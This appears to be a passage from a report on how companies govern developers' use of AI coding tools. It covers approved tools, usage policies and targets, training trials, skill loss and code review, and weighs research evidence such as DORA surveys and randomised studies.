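Neither version is a guide to how much harm a ban would do now. ChatGPT in early 2023 could not work through a code base on its own, GitHub Copilot stayed available in Italy, and account age only roughly measures experience. The rise in VPN searches is more useful to an employer because it happened so fast. Kreitmeir and Raschky point out that many organisations prohibit VPNs and Tor on their own machines, so people probably got around the ban on private devices and home networks. A company firewall would also push people towards private devices and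 networks, where the company can see least of what they do.

Blocks are still useful because they stop people who would have pasted in a customer record without thinking, and these people may well outnumber those who would work around a block. Blocks should also work better against coding agents than against chatbots. A developer can retype a question on a phone, but an agent needs the project's files and a place to run commands, and those are usually on a machine that the company controls.

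### Supplying an approved tool

An approved tool removes the reason for using an unapproved one if it does the same job. At Dinoco and GMT, Copilot only partly met staff's needs. Neumann's team found that it fitted smoothly into developers' work because it was built into their code editor, where the company could also check compliance more easily. Product owners and coaches turned to ChatGPT because they wanted a tool for thinking aloud and drafting text. Dinoco had acquired Microsoft Copilot through its existing Office 365 agreement, which is a sensible way to satisfy a compliance department but doesn't start from what staff are trying to do.

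*You bought the AI tool. Are your engineers using it?* (Kapani, 2026) reports a survey of nearly 600 people by LeadDev, a publisher for engineering managers. Claude Code was in use at 78% of respondents' companies, but only 50% of respondents named it as the most actively used tool. For GitHub Copilot, the figures were 56% and 14%. Dan Moore of the software company FusionAuth sees the gap as a purchasing problem, with engineers bypassing the tools their company approved to find something better.

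He may be right, but the figures do not establish it. A company can adopt five tools but can have only one most used tool, so shares must fall between the two questions unless each company has just one. A company that uses Claude Code for large tasks and Copilot for small ones could name Claude Code as its most used tool, which would count against Copilot even if every developer there used it daily. Moore's advice still holds up. He recommends asking developers before buying, because they would describe a different need from the one in a procurement evaluation.

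A company can easily find out whether its approved tool is good enough by asking staff, in an anonymous survey, what they last used an unapproved tool for. If they used it to summarise a long error log, and they aren't allowed to put logs into the approved tool, more licences won't help. The company has to change either the data rule or the contract the rule is based on. If staff say the other tool gives better results, the company can either pay for it or accept that some people will keep using it.

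### Encouragement and clear rules

Staff may not use an approved tool because they are unsure whether their manager wants them to. Encouragement and a clear policy both address that doubt. The economists Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard surveyed 25,000 workers in Denmark, across 11 occupations including software development, for *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (2025). Where employers encouraged the use of chatbots, 83% of workers had used them, compared with 47% where employers did not.

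The surveys date from 2023 and 2024, when many people had yet to try a chatbot at work, and encouragement may matter less now that nearly everyone has. Employers are also more likely to encourage chatbots in jobs where they are useful, and workers in those jobs would have used them more anyway. Humlum and Vestergaard linked the survey answers to official records and found no measurable effect on earnings or recorded hours, so employers who get people to use a tool may still wait some time for the benefit.

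Advice to managers more often cites a much larger number from DORA, Google Cloud's research programme on how software teams perform. Villalba, DeBellis and Harvey write in *Helping developers adopt generative AI* that organisations with an acceptable-use policy for AI show a 451% increase in AI adoption compared with those without one. Nobody observed use rising more than fivefold as companies introduced policies, although the wording suggests it.

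DORA collected about 1,000 survey responses from developers and people in related jobs. Respondents estimated the percentage of their team's work that AI had supported over the previous three months. They also rated a dozen statements about their organisation, such as whether it encouraged staff to work with AI tools, on a seven-point scale from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree". The analysts fitted a regression, a statistical model that estimates how one answer varies with another while holding other factors constant. Those factors were the organisation's size and industry, the respondent's months of experience with AI, and the other practices. The analysts then simulated teams at the two ends of each scale. The percentages are comparisons between those simulated teams.

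| Practice | DORA's estimated increase in AI use | What a team at 10% would reach |
|---|---|---|
| Openness about plans for AI | 11.4% | 11% |
| Active encouragement | 27% | 13% |
| Steps to ease worries about jobs | 125% | 23% |
| Time to learn during working hours | 131% | 23% |
| Acceptable-use policy | 451% | 55% |

The right-hand column is calculated from an invented starting figure. A 451% increase multiplies the starting figure by about five and a half, and the outcome cannot exceed 100% of a team's work, so the increase is only possible for a team that starts at 18% or less. The estimate therefore describes the difference between teams that hardly use AI and have no policy and teams that use it a lot and have a thorough one. That difference looks very large as a percentage because the starting figure is small.

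The estimate also cannot show that the policy caused the use. As with the support in Giray and colleagues' survey, developers may have been keen on AI before the policy existed. Managers who care about AI will probably also buy better tools, and the regression does not control for enthusiasm. The same person also answered both questions, and a developer who uses AI all day has had reason to look up the rules, while a colleague who never uses it may wrongly report that there are none.

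The similar wording of two statements in DORA's *Survey Questions* (2025) is a further problem. One is about policies that govern the adoption of AI tools, and the other is about policies that let employees clearly understand how and when to use them. Most organisations that have one kind of policy will have the other, so a regression has few cases for separating their effects and can easily attribute to one an effect that belongs to both. DORA does report a very large effect for clear policies and great uncertainty about guidelines on when and where to use AI. A manager would have trouble writing a policy that reflects that difference.

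The finding on compulsory training needs the same caution. Villalba and her co-authors report that compulsory training is associated with small increases in use, and they advise against relying on it. But the closest statement in their questionnaire describes compulsory training that has no value to a person's job, and such training would be unlikely to do much good.

A policy may still increase AI use. An unclear rule puts cautious people off, and it is reasonable to think that a clear one brings some of them back. The Danish data also show a large difference, with AI use about 77% higher among encouraged workers than among others. But a company that expects its own AI use to rise fivefold after it publishes a policy will be disappointed, and such a rise is impossible if more than a fifth of its work already involves AI.

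For its September 2025 report, DORA surveyed nearly 5,000 technology professionals (Salva, 2025, *How are developers using AI?*) and examined whether the benefits of AI depend on how an organisation manages it. One condition it examined was a clear and communicated stance on AI. According to DORA's *The cost of ambiguity*, the signs of such a stance are that developers know which tools they may use, feel that the organisation supports experiments and expects them to use AI, and think that the policy applies to their own role.

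Where respondents reported a clear stance on AI, AI use had a stronger positive association with individual effectiveness, the organisation's performance and the speed of software delivery. AI use usually had no association with friction, meaning obstacles to work, but it was associated with less friction where the stance was clear. DORA is highly certain that the patterns for effectiveness and performance exist, but they could still have another cause. Companies that explain their AI policy well probably explain most things well, and their developers may get more out of any new tool.

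A company's stance on AI can be clear, as DORA measures it, without being relaxed. To gauge expectation, DORA suggests asking staff how mandatory AI use feels at work. Yet DORA's *Impact of Generative AI in Software Development* (2025) advises leaders to encourage AI use without forcing it, since developers trust the tools more when they control how much the tools intervene. A company can probably set a clear expectation without forcing use by telling people that it expects them to try the tools and letting them choose the tasks.

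In May 2026, DORA published a report on the returns from AI. According to a summary in the podcast episode *What the DORA AI ROI Report Really Says* (DevOps Paradox, 2026), productivity dips in the first one to three months and then climbs, so a company that judges a new tool after six weeks may do so during the dip. *DORA 2025* (Harvey, 2025) reports that AI raises the amount of software teams deliver but often reduces stability. A rise in use is therefore not a success by itself.

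DORA suggests measuring whether people understand the policy rather than whether a document exists. Companies can ask staff how clear it is which tools they may use, and count the questions they ask about approval. DORA also warns against changing a policy so often that teams cannot keep up, but rules need revising whenever a vendor changes its terms. A company can handle this by keeping its principles steady and putting the details that change, such as the approved tools and the data each may receive, on a single page that everyone knows how to find.

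### Usage targets

Some employers require staff to use the tools. They count the people who open a tool each week, the hours they spend in it or the tokens they consume. Tokens are the fragments of text that a model reads and writes, and providers usually charge by them, so the company can get the count from its bill. Targets are meant to get people past old habits and the early dip in productivity, and to give the company enough experience to judge the tools it has bought. But staff can use up tokens without doing any useful work.

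Before 2026, Shopify's chief executive, Tobi Lütke, told staff that using AI was a baseline expectation. In January 2026, *Why People Create AI Workslop and How to Stop It* (2026) linked broad orders to use AI with "workslop", AI-generated work that looks finished but leaves the recipient to sort out its problems. In the survey behind that article, 41% of employees said leaders had encouraged them to use AI without giving details.

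Amazon had the same problem with Kirorank, an unofficial leaderboard that ranked employees by token use. Osmonbekov (2026) writes in *Amazon warns against tokenmaxxing* that employees were reportedly running agents on meaningless tasks to climb it, and that Amazon scrapped it in May because of the cost. The same month, Axios reported that an unnamed company had spent $500 million on Claude in one month because it had set no limits on employees' use. By the end of July, The Irish Times' *Companies rethinking approach of pushing staff to just use AI more* (2026) described employers changing their incentives as the bills came in. In September, Lütke complained of "slop grenades", AI-written e-mails and code that make more work for the colleagues who review them.

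Amazon then set out its position in a memo to its software engineers, published on 27 October. *An update from Amazon engineering leadership on the role of the developer* (Terkowitz, 2026) introduces this position as part of a revised description of the engineer's job. The description concentrates on results for customers, the business and the team. It does not define good practice with AI, because any definition would look out of date within a year, but engineers should still learn to use AI in their daily work as soon as possible.

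Terkowitz argues in the memo that a company should judge people by long-term outcomes, but admits that these arrive late and are hard to measure or to separate from everything else going on. Amazon has therefore sometimes used token counts, adoption of AI tools and the number of code changes instead. Terkowitz calls these metrics "deeply flawed" because they are disconnected from what matters. If managers turn them into targets, engineers may run up costs and write more complicated code than the job requires. Yet he also writes that the metrics "correlate well" with the outputs Amazon cares about, and he expects them to keep doing so for some time.

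The two statements are compatible. Token counts can track good work as long as people use tokens because the work needs them, but they stop tracking it when people use tokens to raise their counts. Kirorank changed the reason for using tokens. The correlation Amazon observed when the count was a by-product of work may not hold now that the count is a goal, and the main protection the memo offers against that is engineers' good sense.

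The correlation may also overstate AI's benefit, because strong teams may adopt new tools sooner and would have delivered more than other teams even without them. Amazon is not a disinterested observer, since it sells AI services and says in its introduction to the memo that its view of the engineer's job can serve as a model for customers. But its leaders can see the work of thousands of engineers, and they published the weaknesses of their metrics along with the claim.

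Reports in November were more critical. Slashdot's *Is Mandating AI Use in the Workplace Backfiring?* (2026) quotes a Washington Post article on employers who require staff to use a set number of tokens or spend a certain amount of time on AI platforms. Arvind Karunakaran of Stanford University told the Post that people can use many tokens without creating much value. A report he co-authored found that mandates may raise productivity in the short term, but that employees later tend to feel devalued and disengaged and look for ways to do only what is required. He recommends presenting the tools as a chance to build skills and letting staff experiment and share what worked. In another Stanford survey, one-third of organisations expected AI to reduce their staff within a year, so employees may not welcome an order to use it more.

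Pressure to use AI can distort what staff tell managers as well as what they do. Hale (2026), in *Workers feel pressure to use AI and show off to bosses*, reports that employees overstate how much AI has helped them, even when it slows them down. If a company sets a target for AI use and then asks staff whether AI saves time, they have a reason to say yes.

The best evidence for compulsory use comes from outside the software industry. An online education company in China had an algorithm that suggested which teacher should give a prospective student a trial class, but its sales staff seldom used it. To test it fairly, researchers made its use compulsory for a time. According to CUHK Business School, staff kept using the tool after the requirement ended, which the researchers had not expected. Imperial College London's *Why business leaders should force employees to use AI* supports compulsion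 more generally, on the grounds that it helps people understand what a tool can do and learn to use it well.

This experiment took place inside a working company, so it is stronger evidence than the critics of mandates or Amazon can offer. However, it supports a narrower kind of mandate than a token quota. The requirement was temporary, the tool did one defined job, and the company could see whether the tool's suggestions led to sales. Salespeople would also have found it hard to fake compliance, because their choice of teacher is on record. An engineer told to use 50 million tokens a month can meet the quota by running an agent on a pointless task.

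The case for targets is therefore strongest at the beginning. People who have never used an agent cannot judge whether it would help them, and if DORA is right about the early dip, those who stop after two weeks have seen only the dip. Requiring every developer to try the approved agent on three real tasks within two months, and write down what happened, would get people past that point and be harder to game than a quota. The requirement should have an end date and a spending cap, since requiring use without limiting it can lead to the kind of bill that Axios described.

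Usage figures are more useful for starting a conversation than for ranking people. Terkowitz asks managers to find out why the lightest tenth of AI users on their teams hold back, and to check whether the output of the heaviest tenth has risen in line with their usage. He tells engineers whose work does not benefit from current tools that this is "a finding, not a failing", and asks them to document why and share it.

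Suppose one engineer maintains an old payment system and has stopped using the agent because it keeps misreading an undocumented file format. Another runs four agents overnight and opens a dozen pull requests each morning for colleagues to review. A leaderboard of agent use would put the second engineer near the top and the first at the bottom. A manager who talked to both might ask the first to document the file format so that the agent can read it, and ask the second how many of last month's changes the team had merged and kept.

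## Training developers and supporting them at work

Training has to teach developers how to describe a task to an agent and how to notice when its answer is wrong. A company can require every developer to try the approved agent on a few real tasks, but this doesn't teach either skill. Training also has to address the newer problem that developers who hand over most of their coding may stop understanding code they are still responsible for.

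*Use of Gen AI in the Workplace* (Hashim, Kosar and van der Klaauw, 2026) reports on a survey of a representative US sample in November 2025. A sizable share of workers considered AI training important, but a significant share of employers had yet to provide AI tools or training in them.

### Forms of training

The shortest form of training is a briefing on the rules, which takes about an hour and covers the approved tools and the data each may receive. It prevents mistakes by people who don't know the rules. Discussing cases works better than reading out the policy, so a trainer might show a real error log and ask staff which tools, if any, they would paste it into. A briefing doesn't make anyone better at using the tools, and it has no effect if staff have never heard of the training their policy promises, as happened at one German firm.

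Prompting courses teach developers to include details the model cannot infer. "Fix the delivery charge function" doesn't specify what counts as fixed. A better request gives the input that causes the crash, the correct return value for an empty postcode, and the files the agent must not change, and asks for a test that fails before the change and passes after it.

In *Prompt Coach*, a small study at the consultancy Accenture (Mehra, Singi and colleagues, 2026), 15 professional developers wrote prompts for three programming puzzles, and an LLM scored the prompts out of 100 on eight qualities. The developers averaged about 80 for clarity but only 51 for stating constraints, such as security requirements, and 53 for saying how the code should handle errors. They then spent an hour with a tutoring tool that asks questions about a prompt instead of rewriting it. On three new puzzles without the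 tool, their overall average rose from 63 to 72. Scores for constraints and error handling improved most, and clarity scores did not change.

The study had no comparison group, so some of the gain may have come from practice. GPT-4.1 both powered the tutor and scored the prompts, so the developers may partly have learned to write what GPT-4.1 scores highly. The result concerns only the prompts, and nobody knows whether the code would have been better too. The weak scores are still useful for deciding what to teach.

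Prompting courses often neglect checking the model's output, which is harder to teach. In one exercise, the instructor hands out plausible AI-written code with a planted fault and asks people to find the fault before they run anything. In another, developers write down what a correct answer must do before they ask the model for one. Both exercises take longer to prepare than a set of slides.

Role-specific sessions apply these skills to one job. A tester needs to know that a model asked to write tests for faulty code may write tests that treat the faulty behaviour as correct. Someone who manages live systems needs to know which commands an agent must never run. Product owners mostly need help with documents.

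Workshops on a team's own code teach more than general courses, which use tidy examples. Real projects have undocumented file formats and functions that developers are afraid to change. In a workshop, the team spends half a day working together with the approved agent on a real bug or a tedious upgrade. IESE Business School similarly advises managers to let people experiment during their actual work, but adds that not everyone is an experimenter. Mehra and colleagues also argue that developers should learn on their own code, although they tested their tool on benchmark puzzles.

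Peer experts are colleagues who get time to answer questions and sit with people who are stuck. *Beyond Training* (2025) examines how US employees learn to use Microsoft 365 Copilot through trial and error, discussion with colleagues and their own exploration, much of which happens outside any course. *Developers' Experience with Generative AI Beyond Productivity Assessment* (Brandebusemeyer, Zunic and colleagues, 2026) cites a study in which developers used AI to get quick answers without disturbing colleagues, but still considered their colleagues' answers more reliable. Peer support fails when experts have to provide it on top of a full workload.

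A shared prompt library saves people from solving the same problem twice, but it goes out of date quickly because a trick that helped one model may be useless or harmful with its successor. Facts about the project last longer than clever wording because they stay true when the company changes vendors. They belong in the repository, where developers can correct them along with the code.

Developers need working hours to learn all this. DORA found that dedicated learning time is associated with higher AI use, though higher use is little evidence of what people learn. Developers could spend some of that time on a simple exercise from a study by Brandebusemeyer and colleagues, who observed 22 developers at the software company SAP over four days. Between two controlled sessions, the developers noted when they started and finished each task and rated how mentally demanding and productive it had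 been. Taking part made them more aware of how they used AI and more deliberate about it. In the controlled sessions, developers saved effort when they used either suggestions inside the code or questions in a chat window, but the benefit shrank when they combined both in a single task.

### The EU's AI literacy duty

Training may also be legally required for companies covered by the EU AI Act. Article 4 took effect on 2 February 2025. As first enacted, it requires providers of AI systems, and organisations that use them professionally, to take measures to ensure, as best they can, "a sufficient level of AI literacy". It applies to a software company whose developers use Copilot, even if the company sells no AI. It also covers contractors who operate AI systems on the company's behalf.

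Under Article 4 of the EU AI Act, a company training its staff has to consider what they already know, what they use AI for and whom it affects. An engineer who has worked with agents for a year and a recruiter who uses AI to screen applicants therefore need different training. The article doesn't set a number of hours or require an exam or certificate. In its answers to questions about Article 4, the European Commission suggests keeping an internal record of training and warns that asking staff to read a tool's instructions may not be enough. The Act attaches no specific fine to Article 4, so penalties depend on national law.

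In November 2025 the Commission proposed to lift this duty from companies in a package of amendments called the Digital Omnibus. The Commission and the member states would instead have to encourage AI literacy. Parliament and the Council negotiated over the package in 2026, so guides written during that time may describe a version that never became law. A company should check the current consolidated text of Article 4 before relying on the original duty or the proposed relief.

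Whether the original wording or a weaker one applies matters more to the legal department than to whoever plans the training. Under either, a company that trains people according to their role and records who attended, when, and which tools the session covered would be well placed to show that it had taken measures, while a company with only a slide deck on an intranet would struggle to show that it had taken any.

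### Trials of training

Randomised trials of workplace AI training are still scarce, and most test office work rather than programming. The best known is an experiment that Fabrizio Dell'Acqua and colleagues ran in 2023 with 758 consultants at Boston Consulting Group, described in *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier*. Some consultants worked without AI, some had GPT-4, and some had GPT-4 and a short overview of how to prompt it.

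*Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?* (Cruces, Fernández Meijide and colleagues, 2026) summarizes a study in which consultants with AI completed 12.2% more tasks, worked 25.1% faster and improved quality by more than 40% on tasks within GPT-4's ability. The researchers gave other consultants a business case designed to be beyond the model's ability, in which the figures suggested one answer but interview notes showed why it was wrong. About 84% of those without AI reached the right answer, compared with about 70% of those with GPT-4 and 60% of those with GPT-4 and an overview of prompting.

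The training appeared to make answers worse, but the evidence for this is weak. With roughly 125 people in each group, a ten-point gap between the two AI groups would arise by chance about one time in ten. The evidence that using AI made answers worse on that task is much stronger. A lesson that shows only what a model does well may make people more willing to believe it, which is a good reason to include tasks on which the model fails. Trainers will need to find new examples of failure, since current models are far stronger than GPT-4 was.

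*Generative AI and the Productivity Divide* (Anand and Idan, 2026) examines whether skill in working with AI determines who benefits from it. The 179 participants were Texas A&M University students, mostly engineering undergraduates, who stood in for early-career employees. They studied how LLMs work for at least three hours a day over three days. The researchers randomly assigned them to use either only the free version of ChatGPT or any resources except LLMs. In the exam afterwards, the ChatGPT group scored 56% on average and the other group 48%, a difference of about a third of a standard deviation. Uneven dropout makes the comparison less reliable, because 20 people left the group without ChatGPT and nine left the group with it.

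In Anand and Idan's study, AI interaction competence predicted which students gained most from ChatGPT, while grades and prior knowledge did not. This is their term for the ability to write precise prompts, verify the answers and refine them in several rounds. It is unclear how they measured it, because their methods section lists it among the things students rated for themselves, while their results section describes it as inferred from behaviour. This makes it hard for a company to test its own staff for the same skill.

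Anand and Idan recommend short training in this skill, but their trial didn't test it. Among beginners in the ChatGPT group, those given a map of the topics to study, in a sensible order, averaged 45%, compared with 38% for those given no extra help. The evidence for this difference is weak, though students with the least AI skill seemed to benefit most from the map. An extra hour of study a day made no difference (37%). These results are a reason to give people a starting point as well as time to learn. For a developer new to a project, the equivalent of the map might be one page that lists the main parts of the system in a suggested reading order.

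In *Scaffolding Human–AI Collaboration* (Farach, Cambon and colleagues, 2026), Microsoft researchers compared two kinds of Copilot training in a trial with 388 employees of the clothing retailer Gap Inc., about a fifth of whom worked in digital, data and technology jobs. One group got standard instruction in Copilot's features. The other learned to treat Copilot as a "thought partner", giving it context and feedback over several turns. Everyone then wrote a response to concerns about AI at the company, and an LLM marked each response out of 20.

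The thought-partner group averaged 18.1 and the standard group 17.3, a difference that chance could easily explain. More than two-thirds of the documents got full marks, which left little room for improvement. Full marks were more common in the thought-partner group (77% against 62%), but the researchers chose that comparison after seeing the scores. More than half of the thought-partner group handed in nothing. That group also had its session in the afternoon and the standard group in the morning, so tiredness may have affected the results.

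Earlier the same day, pairs in the afternoon group had to follow a set procedure for using AI together, in which they talked through a plan on a video call and had Copilot draft a document from the transcript. They averaged 10.7 out of 22, while pairs who worked however they liked averaged 15.6. Some of the pairs with the procedure could not connect to the call, and more than a quarter produced no document, compared with 4% of the other pairs. The LLM that marked the documents gave longer ones higher marks, which accounts for about a third of the gap, and tiredness could explain some of the rest. Even so, the result is a reason not to teach one compulsory way of working with AI, particularly one that nobody has tested in ordinary work.

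*Moving Laggards* (Alfaro, 2026) registers a larger trial, in which about 10,000 employees of a large European bank are randomly assigned to get short training sessions, e-mail reminders, both or neither. The trial was due to end on 31 October 2026. Its main outcome is the number of messages employees send to OpenAI's tools, and several of the investigators work for OpenAI. A positive result would show that training gets hesitant staff to use AI. How well they use it is harder to determine, and the trial covers this only through secondary measures such as the range of tools people use.

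*A Field Experiment on the Future of Software Development* (Bennett and colleagues, 2026) may be the most informative trial for software, although it doesn't test training. It randomised 6,806 employees of an Indian IT services firm to work for a day with no AI, with a weaker model or with a choice that included stronger ones. Everyone took tests beforehand, including a measure of AI expertise, and hidden automatic tests marked their code. The trial ran in August, and its registration lists no results yet. If people with more AI expertise gain no more from the tools than others do, the case for prompting courses will look weaker. If they do gain more, companies will still need to know whether a course can teach that expertise. *Teaching Prompt-Based Programming with LLMs* (2026) tested a 45-minute prompting lesson, but with engineering students rather than employees.

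### Learning less while working with AI

Developers learn much of their trade by doing the work, and if AI does it for them, they may finish a task without learning from it. Shen and Tamkin (2026) tested this in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, a study done at Anthropic, which sells coding tools. They recruited 52 programmers who used Python every week but had never used Trio, a library for programs that handle several waiting tasks at once. Participants had up to 35 minutes to complete two small tasks with Trio. All had instructions and web search, and half also had a chat assistant based on GPT-4o that could write the complete solution. All participants then took a quiz, without AI, on Trio's concepts, reading code and finding errors.

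The group with AI scored 4.15 points lower on the 27-point quiz (0.74 standard deviations). Shen and Tamkin put the gap at 17%, though 4.15 out of 27 is closer to 15%. The AI group was not significantly faster, although all its members finished both tasks and four of the 26 people without AI did not. The gap was widest on questions about finding errors. The typical participant without AI ran into three errors during the tasks, compared with one for those with AI, so the group without AI had more practice with errors.

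Shen and Tamkin also watched the screen recordings and sorted most of the AI users into six patterns.

| How people used the assistant | People | Average minutes | Average quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write all the code | 4 | 19.5 | 39% |
| Began with questions, then handed over the coding | 4 | 22 | 35% |
| Had it find or check errors again and again | 4 | 31 | 24% |
| Asked only about concepts and fixed errors themselves | 7 | 22 | 65% |
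| Asked for code together with an explanation | 3 | 24 | 68% |
| Had it write code, then asked questions until they understood it | 2 | 24 | 86% |

The three patterns in the lower half of the table preserved learning, and two of them involved AI-written code. People who typed the code in by hand scored about the same as those who pasted it. Whether people tried to understand what they were using seems to have made the difference.

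These groups are very small, and the participants chose their own way of working. Someone who asks about concepts may be a better learner with or without AI, so the table can't show that teaching people to ask such questions would raise their scores. The people who kept asking the assistant to find their errors had the lowest scores. *Agents That Teach* (2026) makes a common simplification when it says that developers who fully delegated their coding had the steepest decline. A team that discourages full delegation but lets people paste in one error message after another may be tolerating the worse habit.

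Only four of the 52 participants had three years of coding experience or less, so the trial provides little direct evidence about juniors. Participants without AI scored higher at every level of experience, which suggests that using AI reduces learning when developers work with something new, whatever their experience. A senior developer might face something new a few times a year, but a junior does so most days and has fewer existing skills to fall back on. It is therefore sensible for companies to treat some of a junior's tasks as practice, and to let juniors try to understand an error message before an assistant explains it.

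Telling juniors to work without AI may not be enough. In two of Shen and Tamkin's pilot studies, between a quarter and a third of participants in the group without AI used it anyway, even after a stricter warning. The participants were paid online workers with little reason to care about Trio, the Python library used in the study. A junior who knows that a colleague will ask about the code has a better reason to learn it.

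Coding agents may make the problem worse, because they leave people with less to do. In *(Im)Paired Programming* (Balepur, Baumler and colleagues, 2026), 54 computer science students built a variant of noughts and crosses as a web page. One group had an agent that edited their files. The other had a chatbot that gave only short, generic snippets, so they had to write or adapt the code themselves. The agent group finished sooner and with more accurate code, but did much worse on questions about their own programs, by more than 0.8 standard deviations.

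Among students who used the agent, those who knew little about web programming handed in code as accurate as that of students who knew a lot, but they understood it less. A manager who judges juniors by the code they deliver could easily miss this. Students who accepted the agent's changes file by file answered 78% of the questions correctly, compared with 62% for those who let changes through automatically. However, the students who reviewed each file also knew more to begin with, and they still scored below the chatbot group's average.

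Cruces and colleagues, however, found no overall loss in performance after AI use. They gave 1,174 adults in Argentina a business problem, with or without an assistant based on GPT-4.1, then asked everyone follow-up questions without it. The people who had used AI did as well as the others, and the less educated among them did slightly better, by 0.17 standard deviations. Follow-up scores were substantially higher only among those who had both used the assistant heavily and put sustained effort into the task. The task took about 20 minutes and needed no specialist knowledge, so the experiment is weak evidence about learning a programming library. But it is consistent with Shen and Tamkin's trial, where people who stayed mentally involved also learned with AI.

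None of these trials tracked whether the loss of knowledge shown by lower quiz scores led to worse software. Balepur and colleagues came closest. After the questions, their students had to add features to their own games with help only from the restricted chatbot. The agent group did about as well as the other group. They had better code to build on, which seems to have made up for understanding it less. Among students whose first versions were equally good, those who had used the agent did worse.

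*Echoes of AI* (2025) reports a randomised trial in which 151 participants, 95% of them professionals, changed code that other people had written with or without an AI assistant. How the code had been written made no significant difference. That is reassuring about the code, but the trial doesn't show what the people who wrote it still knew. Skill loss might take years to show. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) notes that records of AI use cover many people but don't measure what they can do without it, and that the trials that do measure this are small and short.

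Toolmakers may eventually help with training. *Agents That Teach* proposes a system called SHIELD, in which agents use their reasoning about a task to offer the developer small lessons through a separate channel, without interrupting the work. Shen and Tamkin note that ChatGPT and Claude Code already have learning modes. A company can turn on such a mode for junior developers at little cost, but it can't assume that they will read the explanations.

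### A half-year programme for one team

A programme for a team of eight developers, two of them juniors, could look like this. The hours are a starting point, and no trial has tested this combination.

| Weeks | Activity | Hours per developer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Briefing on tools and data, using cases from the team's work | 1 |
| 2 and 3 | Two sessions on writing requests and checking answers, with planted faults | 4 |
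| 4 to 8 | Notes on three real tasks done with the approved agent | 3 |
| 9 and 16 | Two workshops on the team's own code | 6 |
| 12 | Session for each role, such as testing or operations | 2 |
| 5 to 24 | One hour of protected learning time every fortnight | 10 |
| 8, 12, 16, 20 and 24 | Half-hour exchange of what worked and what failed | 2.5 |
| 25 | Finding faults without AI, then discussing them | 1.5 |
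| Total | | 30 |

The notes in weeks 4 to 8 should record where the agent went wrong as well as where it saved time, because the first workshop will be based on these failures. Each workshop should add something to the repository, such as a description of a file format or a missing test. The protected hours should include a suggested topic for anyone who wants one, since Anand and Idan's students did not benefit from extra time alone.

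One developer acts as the peer expert for two hours a week from week 5 to week 24, which adds 40 hours. Each junior also spends an hour a week with a senior colleague over the same period. One week, the junior explains a change they made with the agent, line by line where necessary. The next week, they track down a bug without AI while the senior watches and asks questions. These sessions take 80 hours, counting both people's time. The whole programme takes 360 hours, a little under 5% of the team's working time over the half year.

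A team that can't spare this much time could keep the briefing, the two sessions on requests and checking, one workshop and the fault-finding exercise, which together take nine and a half hours per developer. The juniors' weekly hour should also stay, because nothing else in the programme gives them regular practice in explaining code and finding its faults.

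## Reviewing AI-assisted code and keeping people responsible

A company can train developers to check an agent's work, but it can't know whether they checked a particular change. Code review provides a second check before the change reaches customers. Reviewers used to assume that authors had at least read their code, because they had typed it. Now a developer can use an agent to submit hundreds of lines without reading any of them, so the reviewer may be the first person to read the code.

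### From the author to the engineer on call

Several people handle a code change between its first draft and the repair of anything it breaks. At each step, the company has a decision to make and needs one person or team who can answer for the change.

| Step | Who answers for it | What the company decides |
|---|---|---|
| Writing | The developer who submits the change, even if an agent wrote all of it | Whether to label AI-assisted code, and how large a change may be |
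| Review | A colleague who did not write it | Whether some changes need a senior engineer's approval |
| Tests and security scans | The team that maintains the checks | Which failures block a change, and who may alter the tests |
| Release | The owner of the system | Whether an agent may merge or release anything by itself |
| Recovery | The engineer on call | How to undo a release, and who finds out what went wrong |

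Suppose an AI agent fixes a crash in an online shop's delivery charge function when the postcode is empty. The change's human author should be able to explain why an empty postcode now gives the standard charge. The reviewer asks whether the shop would rather ask the customer for the postcode. Automated tests confirm that the other charges have not changed, and a security scan looks for known weaknesses, such as a password left in the code. The owner first releases the change to 1% of customers. If the charges are wrong, the engineer on call restores the previous version, and the team works out which step should have caught the fault.

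Tests can miss a lot. For an experiment on AI reviewers, *More Effort or a Different Model?* (2026) collected patches that looked right but were wrong. It took agents' repairs to Django, a framework for building websites, that had passed a well-known benchmark's tests and ran them against a stricter set. Even after exclusions, 83 tasks had a patch that passed the first set and failed the second. Tests are more likely to miss errors when the same agent writes both the code and the tests, because both may contain the same misunderstanding. A person should at least decide what the correct results are.

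The simplest restriction on agents is to let them open pull requests but not approve, merge or release code. If an agent has its own account, the developer who gave it the task can approve its pull request as though a colleague had written it, so no second person has to review the code. The repository should require approval from someone other than that developer. A team might make an exception for routine changes that it can undo in minutes, such as a minor library update that passes every test.

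### What open-source projects ask of contributors

Companies rarely publish their review rules, but open-source projects have to. Anyone may propose a change to such a project, so the maintainers who decide which changes to accept must explain the rules to strangers. The rules are usually stored with the code, along with their earlier versions, the pull requests and the debates about them. Companies keep these records, which may reveal security weaknesses or unreleased products, on internal systems, so researchers who study companies mostly have to rely on interviews and surveys.

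Hora and Robbes (2026), in *AI Policy, Disclosure, and Human in the Loop*, examined 1,000 of the most popular projects on GitHub in May 2026 and found 118 with an AI policy. Of these, 78% allowed AI-assisted contributions (51% welcomed them and 27% only permitted them) and 22% discouraged them. Disclosure of AI use was compulsory in 51%, and 74% required a "human in the loop", which generally means a person must review the code, understand it and answer for it. The maintainers of Ghostty, a terminal program, tell people not to contribute if they can't explain their changes without AI. The maintainers of uv, a tool for Python developers, do not allow autonomous agents. Those of ClickHouse, a database, do not ask for disclosure because they regard AI as a normal tool, like a code editor.

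Disclosure rules are often vague. Some projects ask for disclosure only when AI use is "significant", "substantial" or "meaningful", so contributors have to guess whether a few short suggestions count. The project picoclaw instead asks contributors to choose between fully AI-generated, mostly AI-generated and mostly human-written, and a company could quickly adopt the same categories.

A larger follow-up, *We Permit the Use of AI, but [...]* (Hora, Robbes and Zacchiroli, 2026), covers 281 policies, of which 83.3% permit or encourage AI in code and 14.9% forbid it. This doesn't show that projects are becoming more relaxed, because the follow-up doubled the number of repositories, added 36 well-known projects and organisations, and counted only prohibitions, whereas the May study counted anything that discouraged AI. Only 43.4% of the policies explicitly make the contributor accountable for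 the code. The rules are also new. Of 92 dedicated AI policy files, 84 date from 2026, and maintainers had already revised about half.

Some projects hold contributors responsible through an older mechanism, the Developer Certificate of Origin, in which contributors certify that they have the right to submit the code. The analyst firm RedMonk reports that the Linux Foundation and the emulator project QEMU base their approach to AI use on whether a contributor can truthfully sign it. The certificate doesn't cover whether the code works, so a company that borrows the idea should have its developers confirm that they have read and tested the change.

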